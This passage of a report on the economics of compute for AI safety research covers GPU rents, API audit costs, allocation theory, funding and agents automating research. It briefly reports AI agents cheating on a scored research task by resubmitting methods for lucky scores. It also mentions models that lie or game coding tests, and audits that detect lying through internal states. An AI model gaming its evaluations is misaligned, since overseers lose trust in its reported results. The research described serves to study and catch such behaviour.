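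Larger models still take too long to train on four GPUs. The main models in *Deep Ignorance* have nearly 7 billion parameters, and each would take more than five months on four H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a Pythia model of almost the same size would take 69 days on four H100s and 170 on four A100s. By that ratio, each *Deep Ignorance* model would take about 400 days on four A100s, and the study needed more than one.

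### Renting enough memory for a very large open model

Memory determines how many chips a researcher needs to study the internals of a very large model. The weights of an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters occupy 1.05 terabytes when stored compactly, at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two servers. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 230 for the text the model is processing and the internal states the researcher wants to record.

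At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the 16 GPUs cost about $44 an hour, or $31,600 for 30 days. At $3.53, the median advertised rate that EconoTimes reported, they cost about $40,700 for the same period. In the more common two-byte format, the weights take twice the space, so the group would need four servers and the bill would double.

A group could save money by renting the machines only while somebody is using them. Eight hours a day for 20 working days would cost about $7,000 at the lower price. But the group would have to find 16 connected H100s free every morning and load a terabyte of weights onto them.

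Buying the two servers would have cost about $500,000 at the 2024 prices in *$100K or 100 Days*, as much as renting them for sixteen months. Few of the academics in that survey could have run the model at their own institution, because four A100s hold less than a third of it and two-fifths of the respondents could not have connected two servers.

This budget also covers only running the model and reading its internal states. Fine-tuning all of its parameters would take several times as much memory, because the machines would also have to store the correction that training calculates for each parameter and running averages of past corrections.

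### Paying for an evaluation through an API

Testing a closed model usually costs much less. The cost depends on the number of questions, the length of each exchange, the number of repetitions and the price per token.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which an outsider tries to tell whether a language model is lying. They used between 100 and 3,000 queries for each of four open models. To keep the number of queries realistic, the table below uses the top of that range, 3,000, and repeats each query five times. The second column describes a different kind of test, in which the model works through a long task as an agent. An agent rereads its earlier work at each step, so it takes in far more text than it writes.

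The lengths and prices are assumptions. The prices are $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million tokens it writes. At twice those prices, the bill doubles.

| | Short questions | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,000 questions × 5 runs = 15,000 | 100 tasks × 5 runs = 500 |
| Tokens read | 1,000 each, 15 million in all | 2 million each, 1 billion in all |
| Tokens written | 500 each, 7.5 million in all | 50,000 each, 25 million in all |
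| Cost | about $260 | about $5,600 |

The long tasks cost over twenty times as much, even though there are far fewer of them. The total is plausible, since the agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner cost about $4 an hour in API calls, and 500 two-hour attempts at that rate would cost $4,000. Discounts for text the model has already processed could lower the bill, and using a second model to grade the answers would raise it.

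For the price of the short-question test, a group could rent the 16 H100s for about six hours. Renting would let it see a model's internal states, while an API budget usually buys only more queries. In the lie-detection audits, Goyal and colleagues found that seeing the internal states made the crucial difference, even when the auditor saw only the layer nearest the output. More queries helped modestly.

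By contrast, more queries and more compute helped more than deeper access did in a fairness audit, which measures whether a model treats two groups of people differently. However, Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers they had trained themselves, and by compute they mean the size of the auditor's own detection program, which had at most 200,000 parameters and could run on a laptop. Their results help an auditor choose between access and queries, but they don't show how many GPU-hours could make up for a lack of access.

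### What a price rise does to a fixed grant

Funders usually award money months before anybody spends it. If rents rise by a fraction r in the meantime, the grant buys 1/(1 + r) of the planned hours. The rises since January in this table come from Asianet Newsable's late-October article *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

| Chip | Rise in rent | Share of the planned hours that the grant still buys |
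|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% | 74% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 61% |
| B200 | 120% | 45% |
| H200 | 160% | 38% |

A group that budgeted in January for 20,000 hours on H100s could afford about 14,800 by late October. On H200s it could afford about 7,700. It might move from H200s to H100s to get more hours, if its model fits in the H100's smaller memory.

The loss can be worse than the percentages show, because experiments need complete training runs. A study that planned to repeat a training run five times could complete three runs after the H100's price rise and only one after the H200's. A group planning a single long pre-training run would have to use a smaller model or less text, and might then miss the behaviour it wanted to study.

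Timing can also help a group. A grant spent on H100s at the bottom of the first-quarter price dip bought about 30% more hours than planned, but researchers can rarely choose when a grant arrives or when an experiment is ready.

Grants for hardware also buy less than they did. At the launch price, $100,000 would have bought eleven of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cards. Earlier this year, when the card cost $13,250 according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, it would have bought seven. It now buys six, with little left over for the machines to put them in. According to Network World's *Nvidia to hike prices by 15%*, the company raised prices by 30% across almost its whole range in July and is reportedly planning to add another 15% to servers for delivery in early 2027. A university that could afford ten servers before July could buy seven afterwards,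 and six if the second rise also applies to the model it wants. Universities that bought their chips earlier are unaffected until they need to replace them.

API budgets, by contrast, buy more than they did. If token prices have fallen by nearly 60% since May, as Nvidia says, the same money pays for almost two and a half times as much text. That average may not apply to the model a researcher needs to test, since the newest models tend to be the most expensive.

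When rents rise, researchers with awards of chip time, such as Harvard's, still get the same amount of chip time, and the institution that owns the chips gives up the extra rent it could have charged. If the award is in dollars or cloud credits, the research group bears the increase unless the funder agrees to top up the award.

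## Do prices put non-commercial safety research at a disadvantage?

Prices put non-commercial safety research at a disadvantage because most of the people who benefit from it never pay for it. A research group can bid only what its funders have given it, which may be far less than its work is worth to everyone else. The simplest remedy is to give the group more money to rent chips like any other customer. This works less well when sellers insist on long contracts or prices jump after the grant is awarded, and it doesn't help when the group needs access to a model that is not for sale.

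### Why a safety group bids too little

When compute is scarce, its price rises until demand falls to match supply. If every customer were willing to pay exactly what its work was worth to society, compute would go where it did the most good.

That link does not hold for research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) pointed out that research produces information, which is expensive to discover, cheap to copy and hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards. Patents only partly solve this. To collect the full value of showing that a metal resists heat, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, every inventor who goes on to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find. Arrow expected companies to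 invest too little in research, both for this reason and because research is risky. He thought the shortfall would be largest in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research.

Richard Nelson had made a similar case in a 1959 paper on the economics of basic science. He added that universities and public laboratories are usually better places for such work than companies, because they are more used to publishing everything they find. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of this argument.

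Safety research often fits this description. Tice and colleagues saved up to $55,000 of compute, at October's transaction price, by reusing the model that O'Brien and colleagues had released as a free download. A published model or method becomes more valuable as more people reuse it, but that reuse gives its makers no more money to bid for chips.

So the group's bid is too low, but it is hard to say by how much. Commercial bids are often too low as well. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) notes that companies' discoveries spill over to other firms, which use them without paying. Arrow showed that the inventor of a drastically cheaper way to make something cannot capture the whole benefit, because some of it reaches customers as lower prices. The group's bid probably falls further short than a company's, because a company captures part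 of what its work is worth, while a group that gives away its results captures almost nothing.

The same argument applies to any open research, including cancer biology and climate modelling, so it gives no reason to put safety research ahead of those fields. A low bid may also come from a group whose experiment isn't worth much to anyone. Some safety research does have paying customers. For example, a model that cheats on its coding tests is a worse product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it.

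### A hundred GPU-hours

Suppose there are 100 GPU-hours for sale and two customers, a firm and a safety group. The firm would earn $6 from each hour. The safety group's work is worth $10 an hour to society, but the group has only $200.

The price settles at $6. At a lower price, the firm alone would want all 100 hours, and at a higher price it would want none, leaving more hours than the group could afford. The group gets 33 hours, worth $333 to society, and the firm gets the other 67, worth $400, for a total of about $733. If the group had all 100 hours, the total would be $1,000.

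With another $400 in cash, the group can buy every hour at $6, which closes the gap. The seller receives $600 either way. The firm loses hours it valued at $400 but keeps the $400 it would have paid for them. The funder spends $400 and gets research worth $667, which is a good deal unless it had a better use for the money.

The cash works because the group wants to do the research anyway. A company that would earn only $3 from each hour of compute by doing the same work would not pay $6 for that hour, even with an extra $400 in the bank. A funder would have to offer it a discount of at least $3 on each hour, or a contract to do the research.

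The example also assumes that somebody knows the work is worth $10 an hour. In practice, a funder has to guess, and applicants have an incentive to encourage a high guess.

### Why not just give researchers money?

If a safety group lacks money, it seems enough to give it cash, without interfering in the market for chips. Atkinson and Stiglitz proved a general result along these lines in 1976. As *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) explains, if people differ only in how much they can earn, and their tastes meet a technical condition, a government that wants to help the poor needs only an income tax and should leave the prices of goods alone. The theorem is about households, but the reasoning also applies to laboratories, because a laboratory given cash instead of chips can decide for itself what it needs most.

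A commenter made the same objection to *Just Compute*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum for a non-profit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and share them among academic and non-profit researchers. The commenter asked why a researcher would prefer credits on the charity's own cluster to dollars, which could pay for any cloud or for something other than compute. A group that needs engineers more than compute could use the dollars to hire one.

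The proposer conceded that running a data centre probably involved too much overhead, but still wanted to be sure that researchers could get chips at all. A charity devoted to compute would also be simple to administer and easy to explain to donors. Being easy to explain has little to do with what researchers need, but it could matter a lot if donors would give a billion dollars for chips and much less for general research. Another commenter doubted that donors would favour chips in this way, since they like to support their own favourite research.

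*Just Compute* also argues for buying chips because doing so would leave fewer for the companies building the most capable models. The effect would be tiny at any likely scale. The 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities amount to 0.05% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### When cash falls short

Cash moves compute from one customer to another but does not immediately create more. Suppose a second safety group, just as good as the first, also receives a grant that brings its budget to $600. The two groups now have $1,200 to spend on the same 100 hours, and they bid the price up to $10 an hour. Each gets 50 hours, so the second grant adds nothing to the total amount of research, but together they pay the seller $1,000 instead of the $600 the first group would have paid alone.

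Interfluidity's blog post *Price rationing* (2023) argues that whether to let prices decide depends on supply. In a competitive industry, higher demand mostly increases production. When a few companies dominate and there is little slack, it mostly raises prices, and people with less money lose out. Compute has been somewhere in between. Chipmakers are adding capacity quickly, but in spring 2026 customers had already booked months of it in advance, and a group with a one-year grant cannot always wait.

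Safety research uses so little of the world's compute that more grants would hardly change the general price. They could still raise prices in a small part of the market, for example if several groups were looking for 128 connected chips in the same month.

Minimum contracts are a more serious problem. Suppose the seller in the example offers only 50-hour blocks at $300 each. The group has $200, so it gets nothing, and the total value falls from $733 to $600. Another $100 would let the group buy a block. But a bigger grant may not help if the smallest contract lasts three years, like CoreWeave's. A funder or a university could sign the contract instead and divide the hours among many groups. Arrow suggested something similar in 1962, when he wrote that renting out the necessary equipment would allow research contracts with individuals as well as firms.

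The effect of price swings is harder to judge. If a funder promises compute hours instead of dollars, it bears any rise in rental prices. It can usually do this better than a research group can, because it can spread its purchases over the year, while a single group may have to buy everything in a month when prices are high.

But a group that has been promised hours may not cut its use of compute when there is good reason to. Suppose the value of an hour to the firm, and with it the price, rises from $6 to $13.20, a 120% increase like the B200's. An hour is now worth more to the firm than the $10 that society gets when the group uses it for research. If the group was promised 100 hours and is allowed to sell them, it can collect $1,320 and do more research when prices fall. Otherwise it will use them for work worth $1,000. Prices can also fall after a funder has committed to providing hours,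 as they did in 2024, and then the funder would have done better to give cash.

One commenter on *Just Compute* suggested buying compute early, because an hour of chip time could become far more valuable if AI systems become able to automate valuable research. Ordinary cloud credits are effectively money, so their value would not keep up. Buying early is a bet on the price of compute, and a research charity may not be the right organisation to make it.

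Money and compute don't help researchers get things that nobody will sell, such as the Claude weights and training details that Golechha and colleagues lacked. A researcher can get these only if the company agrees or a law requires it to cooperate.

Handing out compute can also make sense when nobody knows which customers deserve cash. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2013) finds that giving a good out at random and letting people resell it can do better than a market in which some buyers are short of money. Suppose the firm and the safety group each receive 50 free hours. The group keeps its hours and spends its $200 on another 33 from the firm. The total value is now $933, and whoever handed out the hours didn't need to know anything about either recipient.

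Free hours would attract people who only want to sell them. In the best scheme Che and colleagues found, recipients pay a reduced price, and people with little use for the good receive some cash for not claiming it. The cash grant in the example did even better, at $1,000, but only because the funder knew whom to give it to.

### Weitzman's test

In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when prices do better than equal rations at getting a scarce good to the people who need it most. He had in mind goods such as food, legal aid and medical care, where many people think need should matter more than income. A funder might well think of a pool of compute for non-commercial research in this way, though compute as a whole is not such a good.

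Each buyer in the model has a level of need, ε, and a value for an extra dollar, λ, which is high for poor buyers and low for rich ones. At a price p, a buyer wants

x = A − Bλp + ε

units of the good, where A and B are the same for everyone. Across all buyers, ε averages zero and λ averages one, and the two are unrelated. Supply is fixed. Ideally, each buyer would get the average share plus their own ε, which is what they would buy if everybody were equally rich. To score an allocation, Weitzman squares the amount by which each buyer's share differs from this ideal and takes the average.

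With equal rations, a buyer's share is wrong by ε, because the ration takes no account of need. The average loss is the variance of need, V[ε]. With prices, demand does take account of need, but poor buyers get too little and rich ones too much. A buyer's share is wrong by Bp(λ − 1), so the average loss is B²p²V[λ]. The advantage of prices over rations is the difference between the two losses:

δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]

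Prices do better than rations when δ is positive, which happens when buyers' needs vary a lot and their wealth does not. Rations do better when buyers have similar needs but very different amounts of money. A higher market price also favours rations, because it makes differences in wealth matter more.

The table applies the formula to an invented pool of research groups with an average of 1,000 GPU-hours each. Each group's need is 400 hours above or below average, λ is 0.5 for rich groups and 1.5 for poor ones, and B is 200. Each kind of group is equally common. The price rises from $2 to $5 because every group wants more compute than before.

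| Group | Ideal hours | Equal ration | Market at $2 | Market at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| High need, poor | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Low need, rich | 600 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Low need, poor | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Error for every group | 0 | 400 | 200 | 500 |

At $2 the market does better than equal rations, and at $4 the two methods are equally good. At $5 the market gives a rich group with little need more hours than a poor group with a lot of need, and equal rations do better.

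Equal rations would be a very poor way to allocate compute for real safety research. A single training run can take a dozen GPU-hours or 20,000, so an equal share would be useless to one group and far too much for another. But budgets also vary enormously, and GPU rents rose sharply in 2026. Both facts count against allocating compute by price.

Weitzman's second version of the formula uses measurable quantities. Prices do better if the variance in demand among buyers with the same income is more than half the variance among all buyers. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI researchers. The result would also be hard to interpret, because Weitzman assumes that need and wealth are unrelated, but well-funded groups tend to plan bigger experiments.

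Most research funders ask reviewers to judge how much each group needs, rather than giving every group an equal ration. The same method can score the reviewers' awards. Suppose a panel's awards are typically wrong by 300 hours. In the table, the market's error is 200 hours at $2 and 500 hours at $5, so the panel would do worse than the market at the lower price and better at the higher one. As the price rises, a panel can be less accurate and still do better than the market.

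Weitzman's model leaves out the cost of running any such system. *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996) extends the model and finds that rationing without resale is less efficient once the government's distribution costs are included.

### What happens to the money

The model also leaves out where buyers' payments go, which Weitzman warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If a public cluster sells computing hours to companies and spends the income on safety grants, high prices could help the researchers who seem to be priced out.

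*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) asks what a planner should do when a dollar matters more to some buyers and sellers than to others, and the planner cannot tell which ones. The ordinary market price is not always best. If sellers are much poorer than buyers, or the reverse, the planner should charge buyers more than sellers receive and give the difference to the poorer side. If there is great inequality among the buyers or among the sellers, the planner may be right to control the price, even though some people who want to trade at that price will be unable to.

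Price controls help when people's behaviour in the market shows who is poor. In Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way* (2020), Kominers gives the example of people who started driving for ride-hailing companies early in the pandemic. They took a serious risk for a little extra income, so many of them probably needed the money badly. Higher pay would reach them, but there would be fewer rides.

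Buyers reveal much less, and researchers who rent chips are buyers. Someone who pays a high price shows that they can afford it, while the poorest would-be buyers don't buy at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Dworczak and colleagues (2018) found that, under certain conditions, a planner should never ration buyers, however unequal they are, because only cash reaches people who don't buy. If the planner cannot give cash, rationing may be almost the only tool left.

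*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) considers an organisation with a fixed stock of a good to give out and some information about the people who want it. For compute, this might include whether an applicant is a non-profit research group. Giving the good free to everyone in a group can be the best policy if all of them want it and the organisation especially wants to help them, but only if it has no practical way to give them cash. Akbarpour and colleagues also expect that public resources going to corporations should usually be sold at market prices, because the income can do more good elsewhere.

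They find one reason to offer a discount even when cash is available: a low bid may be strong evidence of need. That seems doubtful for research, where a low bid for GPU-hours could come from a poor group with an excellent experiment or a rich one with a dull idea.

In all these models, the value of money depends on how much it helps the person who gets it. But a safety group matters mainly because of what it discovers, and its members may be comfortable already. An earlier model by Condorelli, which Akbarpour and colleagues build on, fits safety research better because it lets the value of giving someone a good differ from what that person would pay. Someone still has to estimate that value for each piece of research.

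### What prices do well

The models of Weitzman and of Akbarpour and colleagues assume a fixed supply, so they leave out one of the main advantages of prices, which is that they encourage production. The Future of Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, objects that other ways of sharing out goods treat the goods as if nobody had to produce them. How people pay for compute affects how much companies build. Neoclouds borrow heavily to build data centres because they expect customers to cover the cost. On a much smaller scale, the chance of earning rent gave one Chinese owner a reason to offer three spare machines. If governments had forced sellers to charge researchers less, sellers would have had less reason to serve them.

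Prices also make customers consider how much compute they need. A group that pays $3.28 for each H100-hour has to ask whether a fifth repetition of an experiment is worth the money, or whether an older chip would do. Applicants for free hours have a reason to ask for more than they need, in case the panel cuts their request.

A market can also respond within minutes, while a review panel may take months. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing*, a commentary on Covid-19 vaccines, claims that American states argued for so long about fair shares that they delayed vaccination and people died as a result. It doesn't estimate the delay. A slow panel could also waste compute, because GPU-hours that go unused can't be recovered. In the example with 100 GPU-hours, a panel that gave them all to the safety group could raise the total value from $733 to $1,000. But if more than 27 of the hours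 went unused while the panel deliberated, the market would have produced more value.

Cash grants also need reviewers to decide which groups deserve the money. But the reviewers do not have to decide which chips a group should use or when, and other customers can use the chips when the group does not need them.

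## Is compute what holds safety research back?

Compute holds back some safety research, mainly pre-training studies and work on very large open models. Most other projects spend far less on compute than on people, and both research groups and funders complain that they cannot find enough good people. This may change if AI agents learn to do research well, because projects could then use compute to do the work of researchers as well as to run experiments.

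A group's bottleneck is whatever it would benefit most from having slightly more of. If its researchers spend their days waiting for chips, hiring another one only lengthens the queue. More chips won't help if the ones it has sit idle while researchers interpret the last experiment. The group may also lack something else, such as access to a company's model, a funder with time to read its application, or an idea worth testing.

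### What projects spend on chips and on people

Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour in their study of automated research. The table converts the compute bills of four safety projects into researchers' time at that rate.

| Project | Compute bill | Researcher hours for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* | $1,220 | 8 |
| *In-Training Defenses* | about $2,700 | 18 |
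| *Steering RL Training* | about $7,900 | 53 |
| One training run in *Alignment Pretraining* | about $55,000 | 365 |

The second and fourth bills are estimates based on October's H100 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The second is probably too high, because the project used older chips.

Each of the first three projects spent less on compute than two weeks of a researcher's time would cost at $150 an hour, and most publishable studies take longer than two weeks. Six pre-training runs, however, would cost more than a full year of the researcher's time. Doctoral students cost much less, and at $40 an hour, eight months of a student's work would cost as much as a single pre-training run.

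A lot of safety research needs little compute. But published compute costs leave out the studies that nobody could afford to run, and some papers, such as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, report running fewer repetitions because compute was limited.

### The shortage of people

Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers is what slows progress in alignment, and that their exciting research directions far outnumber the people available to pursue them. But they had access to Anthropic's training systems, and a team with plenty of chips is bound to run short of people first. A university group might instead say that compute holds it back.

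Evidence from outside the companies is similar. Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research, wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders say that experienced researchers who could help start new organisations are scarce, and that this limits how much money funders can spend. They admit that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. They also don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so Resolution will do little to help people become the experienced researchers other groups need.

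Universities lose many of their best people to industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two different groups, so it doesn't measure how many people leave. The study also covers AI research in general, and a safety researcher who joins a company may continue safety research there.

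Pay explains part of the movement. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, which no university could match. They also point to evidence that industry jobs that let people publish can pay about 20% less than similar jobs that don't, so researchers will give up some money for the freedom to publish. Some may also leave universities because companies have more chips. If so, a shortage of compute is causing part of the shortage of people, and a university cluster might help keep staff. The study of who leaves doesn't show how often this happens, because it doesn't separate access to chips from salary as a reason for leaving.

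### A billion dollars, and who has time to give it away

Funding for safety research has grown very quickly. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Other funders are giving more too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments one safety non-profit received in 2025.

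A billion dollars is a lot for a field in which many projects need a few thousand dollars of compute, but not much compared with what the companies spend. If Coefficient Giving spent all of it on H100s at October's price, it could run about 42,000 of them for a year, or 2.4% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But most of the money will pay for other things, especially salaries.

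Coefficient Giving's staff say they struggle to give the money away fast enough. In May, Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend projects to fund. It expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that if it made one fewer hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. It had also closed an open call for proposals, partly because its staff needed the time to set up new organisations.

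One commenter doubted that the funder needed more staff to pay organisations it already knew, and named five established safety organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave four possible reasons why such an organisation had not received more. It might be looking for money from other funders, its extra plans might be good but below the funder's standard, it might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or it might be waiting for a review. More grantmakers would help in the last two cases, but not when the extra plans fall below the standard.

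Part of the shortage also came from Coefficient Giving's own procedures, which it has since changed. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

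A shortage of grantmakers is hardest on people who need small sums, because someone has to review even a $5,000 request for GPU time. Manifund tries to address this by giving budgets to part-time grantmakers, often researchers who know the applicants' work. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million. Their predecessors gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom for six months of research on the internal workings of models. Manifund chose these examples while raising money for its next round, so they show that small grants can work but not how often.

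### What researchers would do with more compute

An older forum post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, asked researchers whether they would want a shared cluster independent of any university. Its author expected a cluster to make bigger experiments possible and save researchers the hours they were spending on compute applications, server maintenance and software. The post collected answers through a form and does not include them, so these benefits are only what the author expected. The author was also unsure how much demand there would be, since some groups already had large university clusters.

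One reply said that Google was giving researchers free time on its TPU chips, but they had to pay for the storage and ordinary machines needed to use it. According to the commenter, many people left more than $50,000 a month of chip time unused because they couldn't pay for the rest, which cost less than $500 a month. A small cash grant would have helped them more than a cluster. Another commenter, from EleutherAI, offered alignment researchers compute with little bureaucracy. Both comments date from when the A100 was the most sought-after chip, so the prices and offers are out of date, but a grant of chip time can still go unused if nobody pays for the other costs.

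In 2026, Coefficient Giving began encouraging its strongest grantees to consider what they could do with more money, including buying more compute and paying higher salaries. If a funder has to suggest this, some groups may have been asking for too little. They may have been used to scarcer funding, or lacked the staff to use more chips.

Resolution is the clearest case of a group with ambitious plans for compute. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to it, the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much compute it needs. The money will pay for tokens, GPUs, and researchers at well above normal non-profit salaries. A small part will go to other groups as grants.

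Resolution has not announced a separate figure for compute. The $52 million is a poor guide, because some of it may pay for staff and some of the $108 million will pay for compute. A tenth of the full grant, $16 million, would buy 5.8 million H100-hours at October's price, enough for about 290 pre-training runs of 20,000 hours each. Resolution has ruled out large training runs. It wants GPUs for small and medium experiments, and tokens for AI agents that help with mathematics and coding. Its founders expect most of their impact to come from automating research. If that works, they hope to raise at least ten times the $100–150 million they first sought.

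More compute would not solve every problem for a group like this. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who have weak security, and one reason for being large is to spread the cost of good security over many projects. OpenAI also mentions both frontier models and compute when describing research that independent groups often find difficult.

### When compute buys research labour

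A group normally can't turn surplus chips into more researchers. AI agents could make that possible, because a group would pay for tokens and the agents would design and run its experiments.

Chen and colleagues tested how well this works by having agents work on ten known faults in language models. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then invented training methods and tested them on a small open model. They could read each other's results and build on each other's code.

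The agents tried to raise a model's score on three to five safety tests at once. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any score fails to improve, so a method couldn't win by doing well on a single test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one safety test hidden. On all ten faults, the best method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untreated model on the hidden test.

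For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

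The comparison was uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Part of the agents' advantage therefore came from running more experiments, and a human with the same compute might have done better too. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result.

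Even so, the total would be only about $1,300 per fault, not counting the compute for scoring and monitoring. Five agents working for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, and the 75 GPU-hours of training would add about $340 at September's H200 price of $4.56 an hour. By comparison, one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. A university group could afford to run the agents, so long as the faults are easy to measure and the experiments are short.

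Harder problems could make compute a serious limit even for a group with very few people. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent has been working for days, and studying those would take many long runs. If each trial took two days on eight H200s, the same 150 trials would need 57,600 GPU-hours instead of 75 and cost about $263,000.

The agents also didn't benefit from human advice about where to start. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Progress on this sort of problem therefore doesn't seem to be limited by a lack of good initial ideas. People still had to choose the faults, build and check the tests, and watch for cheating. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted the same method to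 get a higher score by chance.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two still unpublished papers from scratch, a task with no score to improve. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

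Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and money for GPUs. The original researchers helped set these budgets so they would be large enough. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand had not expected this. But the agents lacked judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses similar to the original researchers', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

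Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, even after a 24-hour extension. A larger compute budget would probably have made no difference to them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, and the results could be better.

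The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one group succeeded and the other failed. The software differed, but the task is the more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues' agents received a score after every attempt and could keep whatever raised it. The agents in the other study had to decide what counted as a good answer. For now, compute can replace a good deal of human labour on problems with reliable tests, but much less on problems where the hard part is knowing what to test. Resolution is betting that mathematical theory can supply some of the missing checks, although its founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

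### Should funders buy compute now or wait?

If AI agents will soon be much better researchers, a funder might do better to save its money and spend it on their labour later. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss this in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a possible period in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI labour would remove the hiring problems that make organisations slow to expand. On this view, funders should spend most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than before it.

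They also give reasons to doubt the case for waiting. New donors might crowd out those who waited, and people who save for years may change their minds about what to support. MacAskill worries that giving money away well may depend on learning from real-world experience, which AI labour can't speed up. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Investing money before donating it helps less if other donors earn the same high returns. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year, and a donor could add 10% by giving $100 million now. The donor instead holds AI shares until they have risen tenfold, and then has $1 billion to give. But other donors held $10 billion in the same shares and now have $100 billion. If they all give at once, the donor adds only about 1% to what the others give.

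Coefficient Giving favours spending now because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a risk of waiting. If AI research becomes fully automated soon, the safety community may still have most of its money but little time to use AI labour before much more powerful systems arrive. An older model, in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), also suggested that funders should spend faster, at a rate of at least 5% of their capital each year and in some cases up to 35%, when they were spending at most 3%.

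For compute, the answer also depends on prices. If an investment grows by a fraction g while the price of compute rises by a fraction r, it can buy (1 + g)/(1 + r) times as much compute as before. A funder that doubled its money between January and late October 2026 could have bought 48% more H100-hours than in January, but 9% fewer B200-hours. Waiting was much better for anyone who needed tokens, because token prices fell.

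Buying chips now for agents to use later is riskier than paying for experiments that are ready to run. The chips lose value as better ones come out, which is why one commenter on the old forum post advised against building a cluster. But if a funder waits, AI companies may want the best chips and models for their own research and sell less to outsiders, however much the funder offers.

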